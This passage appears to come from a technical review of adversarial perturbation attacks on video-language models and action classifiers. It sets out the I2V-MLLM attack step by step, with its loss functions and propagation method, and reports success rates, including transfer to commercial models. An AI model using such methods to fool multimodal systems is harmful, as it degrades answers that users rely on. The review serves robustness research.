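Lu, Yu and colleagues also ran two methods designed for image-based models. X-Transfer builds perturbations with a large ensemble of surrogates, and AnyAttack first trains a model on a large scale to produce them. The table shows how often each attack changed correct answers from LLaVA-NeXT on SEEDBench, in percent:

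| Attack | Action recognition | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| X-Transfer | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| AnyAttack | 22.5 | 33.7 |
| Momentum on SigLIP | 67.6 | 59.1 |
| TVA on SigLIP | 76.1 | 61.4 |

TVA's surrogate in this test, SigLIP, is an encoder trained on images and text, and LLaVA-NeXT uses it to process frames. The large gap therefore more likely comes from having the target's own encoder, and does not show that video surrogates work better than image surrogates. Perturbations made on SigLIP with a budget of 16 also changed 48.8% of the correct action-recognition answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% from GPT-5 mini, two commercial models whose internals the attacker could not access.

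The VideoMAE experiments in *From Pretrain to Pain* omit an important baseline, I2V, so it is unclear how much worse an ordinary ImageNet classifier would do as a surrogate against the four action detectors. Running I2V with DenseNet-121 and a perturbation budget of 8 would show this. AdaTAD would be the most useful target, especially if the researchers also compared versions with more and less fine-tuning.

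### Whether image surrogates are still practical

Wang and colleagues argue for image surrogates because they are easier to collect and take less compute to train than video networks. The saving in compute matters only if the attacker has to train the surrogate. The video networks used for Temporal Translation came from GluonCV's public collection, and VideoMAE's weights are also free to download, so many attackers can use a video surrogate without training one.

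A video surrogate is not necessarily much slower to attack than an image surrogate. For one 32-frame clip, I2V runs 1,920 images through a classifier. Ten-step Temporal Translation runs 150 clips, or 4,800 frames, through a video network, but the one-step version needs only 480 frames. Without momentum, the one-step version also transferred better than the ten-step version. In Naseer and colleagues' measurements, running an image transformer on eight frames took about 72% as many operations as running TimeSformer on the same frames. The choice of attack can therefore affect speed more than the choice between an image and a video model.

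With an image surrogate, the attacker can also perturb each frame without knowing how the target will sample the video, and has many image classifiers to try.

The best surrogate depends on what the attacker knows about the target. If the target probably contains a particular public video model, that model is the obvious choice. If the attacker knows nothing about the target's origin, a strong image classifier is, on current evidence, at least as good a choice as a video model. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) likewise reports that perturbations made on a video encoder's features often overfit to that encoder, while attacks on image features transfer better to other models.

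An attacker can also use an image classifier and a video network together by adding their feature losses. DenseNet-121 and TPN-101 would be a natural pair to test against the non-local and SlowFast networks, because each works well alone as a surrogate. If this pair did no better than DenseNet-121 with ResNet-101, the video network would be contributing little more than a second image classifier does.

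## From action classifiers to video-language models

To answer a question about a video, a video-language model first samples frames, either a fixed number spread over the whole video or a fixed number per second. *Apollo* (Zohar, 2025) found that sampling a fixed number per second works better. An image or video encoder turns the frames into feature vectors. A smaller module, the projector, condenses these vectors and converts them to the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer from the converted vectors and the question. In *Video-LLaMA* (Zhang, Li and Bing, 2023), the encoder processes each frame separately, and a later module combines the results.

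*Image-based Multimodal Models as Intruders* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapted I2V to video-language models. Its attack, I2V-MLLM (for "multimodal large language model"), computes the perturbation on a model that answers questions about single pictures. The published version, *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026 with some different results.

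### The attack step by step

The main surrogate is BLIP-2. Its projector, the Q-Former, is a small transformer that condenses a picture's patch features into a short list of vectors. The attacker has BLIP-2's weights, the video, some questions about it and the correct answers, and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the video into short segments and take the first frame of each as a key frame. Key frames make up 30% of the video, so a segment has three or four frames.
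2. Let the language model GPT-4o-mini turn each question and answer into a caption. "What is the man doing?" and "eat" become "The man is eating."
3. Add random noise within the budget of 16 to every key frame.
4. Run the clean and attacked key frames through BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former, and compute the loss.
5. Take one PGD step of one grey level. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been 50 updates.
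6. Copy each key frame's perturbation to the other frames in its segment.

The loss has one part for the encoder and one for the projector. For the encoder, the attacker averages the features in two ways. Averaging over the *K* key frames gives a vector *a*ₚ for each of the *N* patch positions, and averaging over the patches gives a vector *b*ₖ for each key frame. With primes for the attacked video, the first part is

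$$L_V = \frac{1}{N+K}\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{N}\cos(a'_p, a_p) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(b'_k, b_k)\Big).$$

Huang and colleagues describe the averages over frames as temporal information, but reordering the frames would not change the averages. These averages favour perturbations whose effects on the features remain after pooling over time. Frame mixing has a similar aim but averages the pixels.

For the projector, let *v*ᵢ be the Q-Former's *N*₁ output vectors for the video and *t*ⱼ its *N*₂ vectors for the captions:

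$$L_P = \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1}\cos(v'_i, v_i) + \frac{1}{N_1N_2}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1}\sum_{j=1}^{N_2}\cos(v'_i, t_j).$$

The attacker minimises *L*_V + *L*_P. The first term moves the visual vectors away from their clean values, and the second moves them away from the captions. Giving either term up to five times the weight of the other lowered the average success rate by only about 2 points.

The attacker hardly needs the correct answers. When Huang and colleagues used the questions alone instead of the captions, the average success rate fell from 49% to 48%.

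### Success rates and two versions of the results

The targets were Chat-UniVi, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, each with a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Vicuna. The questions came from MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, two collections of questions about short videos, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The success rate is the share of questions that a target answered correctly for the clean video but incorrectly for the attacked one.

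The table compares three attacks on MSVD-QA, with results in percent. I2V perturbs every frame using CLIP. The white-box attack uses the target model's weights and perturbs the frames that the model samples.

| Target | I2V, 2025 | I2V, 2026 | I2V-MLLM, 2025 | I2V-MLLM, 2026 | White-box, 2025 | White-box, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 25.2 | 32.2 | 43.4 | 48.4 | 52.5 | 56.3 |
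| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 27.4 | 33.4 | 40.5 | 45.5 | 36.9 | 52.5 |
| VideoChat | 27.1 | 41.1 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 35.0 | 68.9 |
| Video-LLaMA | 30.5 | 36.5 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Average | 27.6 | 35.8 | 55.5 | 58.0 | 47.1 | 60.5 |

On MSRVTT-QA, I2V-MLLM averaged 58.3% in the preprint and 60.8% in the published table, although the published abstract still gives the older figure. Two other image-language surrogates, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, did slightly worse than BLIP-2 on both datasets.

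In the preprint, I2V-MLLM beat the white-box attack on three of the four targets. The white-box attack was probably poorly tuned, since an attacker with full access should be able to do at least as well as one without it. In the published version, the white-box attack is much stronger against LLaVA-NeXT-Video and VideoChat, and it beats I2V-MLLM on every target except Video-LLaMA.

The changes to the other two attacks are harder to explain. Both versions report 32 success rates for I2V and I2V-MLLM across both datasets and all three image-language surrogates, and 15 of them differ. All 15 rose by a whole number of percentage points, between 3 and 14, whereas new experiments would normally produce fractional changes. In nine of these cases, the target's accuracy under attack stayed the same, which could happen only if correspondingly more wrong answers had become right. The published paper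 doesn't explain the changes. I2V-MLLM's rates against VideoChat and Video-LLaMA are the same in both versions.

The success rate also includes answers that change for no particular reason. Huang and colleagues tested FMM, an earlier attack that perturbs only selected frames, with VideoChat as the surrogate. Its success rate was 20.7% on the MSVD-QA questions that Video-LLaMA had answered correctly, yet Video-LLaMA's overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.1%. On MSRVTT-QA the success rate was 30.5%, and accuracy rose from 31.4% to 32.6%. About as many answers had changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Asking the same questions twice about the clean video would show how often answers change without any attack.

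Accuracy counts changes in both directions, so it gives a better idea of the damage. These are the published figures, in percent, with BLIP-2 as I2V-MLLM's surrogate:

| Target | MSVD-QA: clean | I2V | I2V-MLLM | MSRVTT-QA: clean | I2V | I2V-MLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 34.5 | 28.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0 | 43.6 | 29.3 | 29.2 | 27.0 | 19.3 |
| VideoChat | 60.2 | 49.6 | 26.1 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 18.7 |
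| Video-LLaMA | 53.8 | 46.5 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 30.2 | 10.7 |

In the preprint, I2V-MLLM reduced accuracy on MSVD-QA to 38.7% for Chat-UniVi and 33.8% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. I2V lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points on MSVD-QA and only 2 on MSRVTT-QA, while I2V-MLLM lowered it by 29 and 15 points. I2V's average success rate of 30% on MSRVTT-QA therefore greatly overstates its effect, but I2V-MLLM is the stronger attack by both success rate and accuracy loss.

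I2V-MLLM's average success rate on MSVD-QA depends heavily on the budget, falling to 41%, 26% and 18% at three smaller budgets. The 18% is barely above the 15 to 17% that FMM reached with almost no effect on average accuracy.

### Reaching the frames that the target samples

If only the key frames carried a perturbation, a target that samples eight frames would receive on average 2.4 perturbed ones. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* compares this with three ways of propagating the perturbations to the remaining frames. Success rates on MSVD-QA, in percent:

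| Target | Key frames only | Optical flow | Interpolation | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 37.7 | 34.0 | 44.6 | 48.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 23.3 | 32.1 | 39.7 | 45.5 |
| VideoChat | 23.7 | 42.3 | 54.6 | 63.1 |
| Video-LLaMA | 45.9 | 62.4 | 71.2 | 74.9 |
| Average | 32.6 | 42.7 | 52.5 | 58.0 |

Plain copying worked best against every target. At 30 frames per second, a segment lasts about a tenth of a second, so the key frame's perturbation still roughly fits the frames that follow. Interpolation blends the perturbations of neighbouring key frames, which can weaken them. If one perturbation adds 16 grey levels to a pixel and the next subtracts 16, that pixel doesn't change in the frame halfway between. The optical-flow method shifts the perturbation to follow the estimated motion, so errors in the estimate may distort the perturbation.

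Copying also saves computation, because the attacker optimises only 30% of the frames. Optimising more frames brought little improvement. Copying does not explain the lead over I2V, however, because I2V perturbs every frame anyway.

Perturbing every frame also doesn't help much when the perturbation transfers poorly. When the researchers used Video-LLaMA as the surrogate and perturbed only the frames it samples, the attack succeeded on an average of 17% of questions for the other three models. Propagating the perturbations to all frames raised the average to 22%.

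### Shared encoders and late combination

Perturbations made on image models should transfer more easily to a video-language model than to a 3D convolutional network, for two reasons. First, many video-language models use a ready-made image encoder, so the attacker may have the same encoder or a closely related one. Second, many combine frames only after encoding them, whereas even the first layers of a 3D convolutional network may mix neighbouring frames. Training on video has also usually adapted all the weights of a 3D convolutional network.

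The targets differ in how much they share with BLIP-2. Zhang and colleagues built Video-LLaMA on BLIP-2's image encoder and Q-Former and kept both frozen. *VideoChat* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) also starts from BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former, with most of their weights frozen, but adds a module that relates frames to one another. *Chat-UniVi* (Jin, Takanobu and colleagues, 2023) uses a CLIP encoder instead. It groups similar frames into events and averages similar patch features within each event, which might cancel some of the perturbation's effects. LLaVA-NeXT-Video does not use BLIP-2's components either.

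The success rates follow this division. I2V-MLLM succeeded on 75% of questions for Video-LLaMA and 63% for VideoChat, but on less than 50% for the other two. Against Video-LLaMA, the attacker has the exact weights that process each frame and lacks only the later stages, so the attack is black-box in a rather weak sense, much like the Transferable Video Attack on action detectors built on VideoMAE. VideoChat's lower rate is consistent with the idea that combining frames earlier hinders transfer, but two models are too few to establish it.

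Huang and colleagues also tracked the similarity between clean and attacked features in BLIP-2 and in each target as the attack proceeded. The similarity in BLIP-2 had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity in every target, and exactly 1 for VideoChat and Video-LLaMA. They conclude that the attack transfers better when the correlation is higher. The perfect correlation for VideoChat and Video-LLaMA is unsurprising, because their features come largely from the same frozen network as BLIP-2's.

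A shared encoder is not enough by itself to make an attack transfer well. The I2V baseline used CLIP ViT-L/14, the same type of encoder as in Chat-UniVi, but did no better against Chat-UniVi than against the other targets. I2V-MLLM did better against Chat-UniVi using BLIP-2, which is less closely related to it. The loss must matter too, but the comparison changes the surrogate and the loss together, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from attacking the link between pictures and text, the explanation Huang and colleagues suggest. Running I2V-MLLM's encoder loss on CLIP would help separate the two effects. If sharing an encoder matters most, Chat-UniVi should then become easier to fool than Video-LLaMA.

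With an image ResNet-101 as the surrogate, I2V succeeded on 62 to 75% of videos against 3D convolutional networks, compared with 28 to 36% of questions here with CLIP as the surrogate. Because the surrogates and tasks differ, these results do not show whether video-language models are easier or harder to attack in general.

*VidDoS* (2026) tests attacks meant to make video-language models waste computation by writing very long answers. Two attacks designed for images barely changed the length of the answers, and *VidDoS* attributes this to the models' averaging over frames. Its own universal perturbation made one model, Video-LLaVA, write about 463 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 31. Combining frames late may therefore protect a model against attacks that need one specific behaviour, but offer less protection when any wrong answer will do.

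The four target models in the I2V-MLLM experiments date from 2023 and 2024. There is evidence that image perturbations transfer to much newer commercial models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, made perturbations on an open model and, without querying the commercial models, reached success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is an open question whether similar perturbations would work as well on video.

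### Questions about actions and questions about objects

Huang and colleagues do not report separate success rates for questions about actions, such as "What is the man doing?", and questions about objects. Their closest test uses videos from ActivityNet-200, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the targets' answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including temporal understanding and attention to detail. Since the lowest possible score is 1, the table also shows what share of its score above 1 each target lost under I2V-MLLM.

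| Target | Temporal, clean → attacked | Share lost | Detail, clean → attacked | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 1.75 → 1.18 | 76% | 2.07 → 1.46 | 57% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 1.97 → 1.55 | 43% | 2.54 → 2.23 | 20% |
| VideoChat | 1.52 → 1.22 | 58% | 2.06 → 1.41 | 61% |
| Video-LLaMA | 1.64 → 1.34 | 47% | 1.89 → 1.33 | 63% |

Temporal understanding suffered more than attention to detail in two models, and less in the other two. The temporal scores on clean videos were already close to the minimum, so these models had little temporal understanding to lose. The categories also match actions and objects only loosely, because a single frame is often enough to recognise an action.

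In tests of the Transferable Video Attack, LLaVA-NeXT's answers about actions did change more often than average, but that attacker had access to the target's own encoder. For I2V-MLLM, sorting the existing MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA answers by question type could answer the question without a new attack. The comparison would also need the rate at which each type of answer changes on clean videos, since answers about actions may be less stable even without an attack.
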